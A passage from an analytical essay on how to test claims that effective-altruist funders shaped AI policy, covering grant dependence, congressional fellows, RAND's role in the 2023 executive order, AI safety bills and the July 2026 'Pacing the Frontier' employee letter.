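Both totals are also incomplete. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains that super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits of Build American AI's type don't. Public First has the same legal form. AI companies' federal lobbying reports understate their political spending because they include the cost of trying to influence officials but leave out gifts to super PACs and most advertising.

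The best-documented contest between the two networks is the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put spending by AI and tech groups for and against him at more than $29 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a slightly lower total. Industry groups had spent $2.4 million against Bores by April, and Leading the Future's share eventually reached about $8 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, rebuffed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the money did not simply buy support.

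### Capacity, dependence and motive

Funding records are good evidence of how much work an organization can do. For example, Epoch AI can roughly triple in size because Coefficient renewed its grant, and it will publish more as a result. The records don't show whether another funder would have paid for this growth.

Funding figures can also show dependence if you compare them with the recipient's whole income. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which would have had great trouble replacing them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was large, but OpenAI's founding donors had announced $1 billion, so losing the grant would have threatened OpenAI much less.

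Motive is harder to read, because a donor's interests may conflict. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, strict limits on AI could make them poorer, which counts against the claim that they fund warnings for profit. It fits better with the opposite complaint, that such donors go easy on AI companies. Stan raises a related worry about Redwood, which helped to investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood is funded largely by Coefficient, which expects a wave of new philanthropy if AI companies do well on the stock market. Some organisations try to avoid such conflicts of interest. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

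### Did the money buy the opinion?

To show that a donor bought a recipient's opinion, a critic needs evidence that the money changed it. A useful test is whether the recipient held the opinion before the funding began. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, while Open Philanthropy's AI programme dates from 2016. A grant can't have bought a view the institute had held for more than ten years, though it may have helped the institute stay open.

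CAIS is a harder case because it has depended on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its money, so there is little record of what it said without that support. An investigator would have to look at what its founders and staff had written earlier. This test is imperfect, because ambitious people may adjust their views to what they know a funder likes before they apply for money. The safest comparison is with what they wrote before any such funder existed.

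Another test is whether recipients contradict their funders. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, whereas an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth. Transformer, which names Coefficient as its primary funder, has published a long article on the risk of groupthink in a field that Coefficient dominates. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a sharper conflict at SaferAI, whose main funder, Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and whose advisory board includes an Anthropic researcher. SaferAI has nevertheless issued three downgrades in its ratings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that the arrangement is a problem regardless of the ratings, because SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the downgrades are still evidence that the money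 didn't dictate the results.

Funders can also alter a debate by choosing whom to support, without asking anyone to say anything, and neither test rules this out. Suppose a hundred researchers are evenly split on whether AI needs new laws, and a grantmaker gives full-time jobs to forty who say yes and ten who say no. The public will mostly hear from the fifty with jobs, and 80% of them will favour new laws, though nobody has changed their mind. The effect can also work against restriction. Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal doesn't prove that motive, but the groups that funders turn down belong in the comparison as much as those they support.

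David Sacks goes further and argues that the money has shaped public opinion. He told his followers that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect the answers. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about extinction. Weiss-Blatt's half-billion total excludes spending on bias and jobs, so the money she counted is a poor explanation for those fears.

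## How to trace people and proposals into government

Donors can pay for staff as well as research. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was financing more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find government jobs. The story remains some of the most specific evidence that effective altruists placed people near those who write AI laws.

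### The Horizon fellows

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of them had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that deal with AI.

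Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence is hard to accept. Open Philanthropy had published a list of the 2022 fellows and their host offices, including Heinrich's, and Horizon announced on social media in August 2023 that its new fellows were starting work. But a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow might still not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

Open Philanthropy replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and host offices choose each other and agree on the work, and that Horizon turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon's other supporters include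 the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

These replies plausibly describe how Horizon runs now, but the programme began closer to its funder than they suggest. Open Philanthropy (2022) put $2,869,940 into the first cohort, under the name "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship". It already knew Zwetsloot through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped launch with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. A funder that chooses a programme's director can have a good idea of what sort of fellows the programme will select, even if it doesn't pick any of them itself.

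In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the executive branch. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited fellows. Two of Horizon's own profiles mention work on controls over chip exports to China, which many effective altruists support. An unnamed source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and that some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder, an objection that applies even if no fellow ever did a donor a favour.

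### What has to be added to "a fellow worked there"

A name on a staff list shows that a person had access. To show that they had influence, an investigator also needs to know what they wrote and what the office's position was beforehand.

*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) is one of the few public accounts of what fellows do, and a good one. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Mars rovers, advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). She helped develop a list of ideas for AI bills, and Kelly gave feedback and set priorities. One idea became a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, which Kelly introduced with Rounds in July 2024. Fellows can evidently start legislation, so critics are right to care who pays them. But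 Kelly chose among the ideas, and a fellow whose ideas he disliked would not have produced a bill.

Nothing comparable is known about the fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks had served on the House committee on competition with China before he moved to the Senate in January 2025, so he probably didn't need a fellow's influence to be suspicious of chip sales to China. The Senate put his proposal into its defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025.

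The dates also weaken the case that fellows influenced the other senators. Heinrich co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the first cohort. Sam Altman recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, before that year's fellows started work in the summer. Senators who already care about AI are also the most likely to ask for an AI fellow. A fellow might still have changed the details of a bill, but only drafts, emails or interviews could show that.

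Horizon is one of several such programmes. AAAS has 36 congressional fellows, according to Wagstaff. Its AI cohort of six in 2023 included someone from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped to pay for that cohort. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, the same number that the Washington Examiner counted in Congress for Horizon over several years. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. If funders shape policy by paying for fellows, these funders have shaped it too, and they want different things.

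Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies whether they were using outside staff to carry out Biden's AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The committee also published a text of a Senate AI bill that had a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows. Horizon has continued its work under Trump. Its *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced a new fellowship to move experts quickly into federal offices.

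### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The best-documented case of EA-linked people helping to write a government measure is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. That December, Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that works mainly for the US government, had played a key part in it. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* notes that Politico described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior scientist Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists. The two worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND.

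Accounts differ on how much RAND wrote. Cruz's letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had given advice on request. But days before the signing, Matheny had told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that was not directly involved, told VentureBeat that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". These accounts are consistent if Alstott and his colleagues did the work and Matheny did not.

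Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year, to spend at Matheny's discretion. It describes a first gift of $5.5 million, which Matheny used for a policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates the other $10.5 million to October, too late to have paid for much work on an order signed that month. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, so Cruz is wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

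Cruz also writes that the order "captures all six" recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Anyone can check this by comparing the testimony (Alstott 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*) with the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's request | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Required reports on clusters; called for identity checks on foreign customers only | Partial |
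| Make developers secure models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Made developers report what security they had | Partial |
| Have independent assessors review these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results | None |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour in the reporting rules | None |
| Check the identity of people who order synthetic genes | Set up a screening framework and tied federal research money to it | Partial |
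| Screen synthetic genes for dangerous sequences | Same framework | Partial |

Cruz is right about the topics. On substance, the order has four partial matches, which at half a point each score 2 out of 6, or 33%. A more generous reading of the third row might raise that to 42%. That row matters most here because it covers holding back unsafe models, the only request that would have directly restricted frontier AI.

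Even where the two texts look alike, the order was often milder. Alstott gave clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example of what to report. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of the time, does about 10¹⁵ per second at the precision then usual for training, so the threshold was equivalent to about 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips. Counting faster, less precise arithmetic would lower that figure, though not to 10,000.

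Both set the line for models at 10²⁶ operations, but a search for earlier uses shows that the number did not originate with Alstott's testimony. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already offered it as an example in July. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. People with EA ties therefore helped spread the number, along with company staff. The clause on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also had a precedent. Nevo pointed out that companies had promised the White House such protection months earlier.

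The order of events is also less clear than it looks from the dates. Alstott testified six weeks before the signing, when the White House was probably already drafting. If he had been advising the drafters, his testimony may partly reflect what he knew was coming.

RAND's part in the order is therefore good evidence that EA-linked people helped to draft policy, but it doesn't show that they wanted AI development to stop. In April 2023 Matheny told senators that negotiating a verifiable pause would be "very difficult", Defense Daily reported. People worried about AI greeted the order with what thezvi called "cautious optimism".

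CSET raises a similar question about staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), CSET's founding director, Matheny, brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House in 2021 or 2022. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and the article concedes that ties to CSET don't prove its donors dictated anything. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* charges that CSET in effect directed the export rules of October 2022. Those rules aim to slow Chinese AI, and many American politicians supported them because they wanted the United States to develop AI faster.

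Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* counts him among the infiltrators. He was also one of the best-known researchers in the field. Nevo notes more generally that most people with long experience in AI safety have met effective altruists, who were until recently among the main groups working on it.

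### Comparing requests with results

The table for Alstott's testimony is a small example of what political scientists call preference attainment, which measures how closely what a government enacted matches what a group asked for. Klüver (2011), in *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying*, did this for 56 policy issues in the European Union, using text analysis to place lobby groups' submissions and the resulting laws on the same scale. She found that a group's success depended heavily on the size of the coalition that wanted the same thing.

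Let *p* be the group's position on such a scale, *q* the law before and *r* the law after. Then:

gain = |*q* − *p*| − |*r* − *p*|

Suppose 0 means no rules and 10 means a ban on training frontier models. The country starts at 0, and the government introduces a reporting duty, worth 2. A group that wanted the ban was 10 points from its goal and is now 8 away, so it gains 2 points, a fifth of what it asked for. A company that wanted only a reporting duty also gains 2 points, which is everything it asked for. Measured by the share of its request that was met, the company did much better, although it may have agreed with the president without influencing the decision.

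A match between a group's proposal and a government's policy doesn't prove that the group had influence. The politician may have held the view already, or someone more powerful may have asked for the same thing. Groups also adjust their requests to what they think they can get, which makes cautious groups look effective. A poor match doesn't rule out influence either, since a government might have introduced a reporting duty because a group asked for a ban.

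Trump's own policy shows why a match between a proposal and a policy doesn't prove influence. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes an order that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Still, government access before release is closer to Alstott's third request than anything in Biden's order. If a match proved influence, Trump's White House, which denounces effective altruism, would look more open to EA-linked advice than Biden's.

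An investigator who checks enough groups can also find matches between their requests and the law by chance. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found several new organisations, most of them linked to EA by funding or by their founders' past. Some sought limits on advanced models and others tighter chip exports. If ten groups each made five requests, and each request had an independent 10% chance of becoming law for unrelated reasons, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An investigator should therefore choose the groups and write down their requests before reading the law.

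A stronger test is whether a proposal's text changed in the direction that outsiders urged. Yackee (2006), in *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch*, compared US agencies' draft rules with the final versions to see whether the changes matched those requested in public comments. The same comparison is possible for AI bills whenever successive drafts are public.

### What happened to the bills

The third column of the table below gives the closest published request from someone with a stated tie to EA. For some of the federal bills, the request resembles the bill but isn't evidence of lobbying. Jaan Tallinn's priorities are those of his Survival and Flourishing Fund.

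| Measure | Sponsor or drafter | EA-linked request | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI, 2023 | White House, with RAND's advice | Security and independent tests above 10²⁶ operations; power to hold back models | Signed with reporting duties; revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Senator Scott Wiener; the Center for AI Safety's political arm was a sponsor | Safety plans, a shutdown capability, audits and legal penalties | Vetoed September 2024 |
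| SB 53, California | Wiener; the Secure AI Project was a sponsor | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law since September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes | Safety plans and incident reports, as in SB 53 | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Representative Lori Trahan | Outside assessment of dangerous models (Alstott) | Not law |
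| MONITOR Act, federal | Senator Adam Schiff | Review before release (Alstott) | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act, federal | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Speed limits and liability (Tallinn) | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal | Members of Congress | Off-switches (Tallinn) | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft, federal | Anthropic | Liability and speed limits (Tallinn) | Anthropic promised to revise part of it |

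SB 1047 is the clearest case of an EA-linked group behind a bill. California lets outside organisations formally sponsor legislation, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund did so openly, which counts against any charge of concealment. Its co-sponsors were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against algorithms in bail decisions. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls Biden's executive order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 a few months after the order, so the 10²⁶ figure could have reached California through the order, the center or both.

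The threshold was also the bill's weak point. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete because smaller models were growing more capable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly for that reason. He then asked a group of experts to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

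SB 53 drew on that group's report, which recommended more transparency. Its sponsors included the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's Future Fund. Anthropic endorsed it. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. An account of SB 53 that covers only the sponsors or only the report would miss the influence of either Li and her colleagues or effective altruists. Comparing SB 1047, the report and the final law suggests that the law's subject came from SB 1047 and its backers, while the report heavily influenced its requirements.

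New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest part in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls 10²⁶ operations of training compute a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, although the European Union chose 10²⁵. Regulators who adopt the 10²⁶ threshold now may be copying other regulators.

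Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. His December 2025 executive order sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”*, 2025). A draft criticised California's AI transparency law for its reporting requirements, but the signed order does not mention that law (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law.

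Up to the end of 2025, governments had enacted EA-linked proposals for disclosure about AI but had rejected or removed those that could have stopped a release. This pattern could mean that effective altruists helped set the agenda but could not decide the result, or that politicians generally find disclosure easier to pass than prohibition, whoever proposes it.

The federal proposals of 2026 go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's bill would require approval before release. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and let the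 government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to Tallinn's list. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own calls for pacing had given Congress other reasons to act. Whether the bills of July 2026 were part of a common plan is a separate question about coordination.

Bills shouldn't be scored by their titles. In the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, "kill switch" could mean that a company must be able to turn off its own model or that the government is allowed to turn it off, and a group might support the first but oppose the second.

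### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft proves that the company wrote, or at least promoted, legislative text, which is more than anyone has shown about most EA-linked groups. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

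Critics who make the charge against EA can cite the draft as evidence of the movement's reach only if they count Anthropic as part of it, and they then have to explain why an EA company wanted to make it so hard to block a model. The draft better fits the opposite complaint, that people close to EA protect the AI companies, though Anthropic may also have thought Congress would pass only a modest bill.

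If a member of Congress later introduces a bill with the same court test in the same unusual words, the leaked draft would be strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

### The British summit and institute

Britain went from a light-touch AI policy to hosting the first AI safety summit within a few months of 2023, and Matsakis notes that Politico tracked EA's influence there too. In June, Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead its new AI taskforce. Hogarth had already argued in an April essay in the *Financial Times* that the race to "God-like AI" needed to slow down, so he held this view before his appointment. Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce's advisory board, had a clear tie to EA. The board also included Yoshua Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, who did not need effective altruists' help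 to reach the prime minister.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It studies and tests models but cannot stop a company from training or releasing one. British policy has delivered much of what people who wanted governments to test frontier models asked for, but almost none of what the pause letter of March 2023 called for, which was a government moratorium if the companies would not stop.

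Cruz has looked for influence in the other direction, from Britain to Washington. FedScoop reported that in November 2024 he asked the US Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent, citing a conference in San Francisco that the centre planned to host with the British institute. The planned conference is evidence that the centre worked with the British government, but it is little evidence of which influenced the other.

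## How to test a charge of coordination

People who want the same policy often plan together, and most of that planning is ordinary politics. Charities agree on who will talk to which minister, and unions call strikes for the same day. Proof that effective altruists coordinated in the summer of 2026 would not by itself show that they did anything wrong. A critic also has to say what kind of coordination took place and whether the people involved hid it.

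### From shared belief to hidden direction

Coordination can be thought of as a ladder. Each rung is a more serious charge than the one below it and needs different evidence.

| Rung | What people do | Evidence that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | They act alike because they think alike, without a joint plan | Separate texts, differing demands, surprise at one another's actions |
| Open campaign | They plan together and say so | A common text, named organisers |
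| Undisclosed help | They speak for themselves but conceal who is helping them | A contract or emails with the helper, dated before a public denial |
| Hidden direction | They say or do what somebody out of sight has decided | Instructions about what to say and when, or payment that depends on it |

Undisclosed help differs from hidden direction in who decides what the researcher says. A researcher who quietly hires a publicist still makes that decision. Under hidden direction someone else makes it, and the public takes that person's opinion to be the researcher's.

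Astroturfing is organised advocacy disguised as spontaneous public feeling, and it usually involves someone secretly directing a whole crowd. In a well-known American example from the 1990s, the National Smokers Alliance presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers, but the tobacco company Philip Morris had paid a public relations firm to set it up. Some of the best evidence came from the company's internal documents, which became public through lawsuits. Investigators rarely get documents that good, so accusations of hidden direction often rest on who knows whom.

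Personal ties are poor evidence for a charge of coordination because they are consistent with every level of coordination. A clue supports a higher level only if it would be surprising at the level below.

Critics also rely heavily on timing, which is weaker evidence than it looks. An alarming event can prompt many people to speak in the same week. One person speaking out can also prompt others to do so without any plan. Suppose ten researchers at a company privately fear AI. One will speak out regardless, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, all ten may do so within an hour, which will look rehearsed to an outsider. If the first had kept quiet, nobody would have spoken. Economists call this a preference cascade, and it belongs on the rung of shared belief.

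### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary. The letter is often described as a demand to slow AI down, but it did not ask anyone to do so at once.

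The number of signatures depends on the date. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 late on the first day. A copy of the letter from 29 July has 1,171, and Fortune reported more than 1,200. A large share of the signatories came from OpenAI; Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, put that number at 394.

Many of the signatories were senior. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. According to Stan, Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

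The organisers disclosed "organizational support" from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The most detailed accusation of coordination starts from this disclosure. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accuses Silicon Valley's effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown imposed by the government. It also accuses them of using the letter, the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the debate on AI safety.

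Wang wrongly describes the letter as a call for the government to slow down the frontier of automated AI development. The mistake matters because a network that wanted a compulsory slowdown got a letter that doesn't include that request. The organisers may have kept the request modest to attract more signatures, but then the signatures are not evidence of support for anything stronger.

The rest of the argument is a chain of connections between the two nonprofits and EA. They vary a good deal in strength.

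The first connection is Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, who has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015. The account alone is weak evidence, but Wang also found that Hedley spoke at EA Global in San Francisco in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the movement, from 2024 to 2025. Together these are good evidence that Hedley has belonged to EA circles for about ten years.

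The article adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. This doesn't strengthen the case against Hedley, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, more than a year before he became a director at Longview. Hedley is also a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. That is a real tie, but a large part of the field has the same one.

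The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is much weaker. Wang reports that Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, "founded by fellow effective altruist Jason Crawford". Wang gives no source for that description of Crawford, and it is probably wrong. Crawford is a leading figure in progress studies, a separate movement that aims to understand and speed up technological and economic progress. In 2021 he asked readers of the EA Forum to help him work out where progress studies and EA disagreed about existential risk. He therefore has a Forum account, but having one is little evidence that someone is an effective altruist. If Crawford is not one, Adler's old job does not tie him to EA.

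Hedley and Adler also used to work at OpenAI. Wang leaves this out of the argument, though their time there explains at least as well as EA does why people at the AI companies would know them and accept their help.

The next link is Adler's donation on 22 April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a campaign committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic. The money went from Adler to the committee, so it can't have been a payment to him. The donation shows that he and Anthropic support some of the same candidates. It ties him to EA only if Anthropic counts as part of the movement, which is disputed.

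Encode AI's funding is the strongest link. Its funders include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn openly wants speed limits for AI, so he would presumably be pleased to see Encode help with such a letter. But Wang found the fund on Encode's own public list of supporters, which is evidence against concealment. There is also no sign that the fund asked for the letter or saw it in advance.

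The last part of the argument concerns timing. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, members of Congress introduced two AI bills on 23 July, and the letter came out on 28 July. The letter can't have prompted the bills, which came five days earlier. Wang notes that the sponsors of both bills had accepted donations from Anthropic. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so such donations come from a company's employees and its political committee. They show that people at Anthropic liked these two politicians, but they don't establish a joint timetable.

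### How long the letter was in preparation

Wang calls the letter the first mass advocacy attempt "orchestrated in the aftermath" of the break-in. If so, the organisers had seven days to prepare it. Nobody has published the date of the first draft, but there are several clues to it.

The number of signatures grew by only 37 between Stan's report and the copy of 29 July. The organisers had therefore collected nearly all of the early names before they published. If they had started after 21 July, they would have needed about 162 signatures a day (1,134 ÷ 7) from employees of rival companies. That is possible, since a link can spread through an office in an afternoon. But the organisers also persuaded several chief scientists to sign and two companies to endorse the text officially, and those companies' lawyers would have wanted to read it.

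The wording also suggests an earlier start. The letter does not mention the break-in. It is about the automation of AI research, which was already under discussion. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, in June Anthropic had proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause. Axios reported that the AI Futures Project recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China on 9 July. The word "pacing" probably came from inside OpenAI. All the material for the letter was available before 21 July.

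Work on the letter therefore probably took weeks and began before the public heard about the break-in. OpenAI's staff may have known about the break-in earlier, so it could still have influenced them. It could also have affected when the letter was published.

An early start helps Wang's case by showing that the letter was planned in advance, though any letter with a thousand signatures has to be. It also hurts his case, because organisers who had been at work since June or early July were not inventing a response to the break-in, even if they may have been glad of the attention it brought.

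### Which rung the letter belongs on

Shared belief can't fully explain the letter, because somebody had to write it and collect the signatures. The remaining explanations to compare are an open campaign and hidden direction, in which a funder or other body that the organisers did not name decided what the letter would ask for or when it would appear. The table applies the likelihood-ratio method using illustrative numbers, including a starting 20% chance of hidden direction.

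| Finding | Probability if hidden direction | Probability if open campaign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hidden direction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some organisers have EA ties | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The organisers named the two nonprofits | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Signatories disagree in public about slowing down | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 5% |

The forum account, the past jobs and the shared funders share one row because such ties tend to go together.

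The disclosure makes the biggest difference. A critic could reply that a clever coordinator would let the intermediaries be named in order to look honest. Allowing for this by raising the first figure in that row from 0.2 to 0.5 brings the final probability to about 12%, still below the starting point.

The public disagreement is weaker evidence, but it is easy to check. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped that the companies would start designing it voluntarily. Someone directing the signatories to send a single message would probably have asked for more uniform comments. Schulman's comment also describes the purpose of an open letter, which is to show people who worry privately how many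 of their colleagues do too.

The letter was therefore an open campaign, and people with ties to EA helped to organise it. Wang has shown this much, though the organisers had already disclosed the nonprofits' involvement. The verdict would change if a message from before 28 July showed Tallinn's fund, Coefficient or another outside body telling Guidelight or Encode what to ask for. The file of early drafts, with names and dates, could also show who wrote the text. If the nonprofits wrote it and the employees only signed it, the letter would still be an open campaign, but calling it a statement by employees would be rather misleading.

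### What Jacob Coxon said and how he announced it

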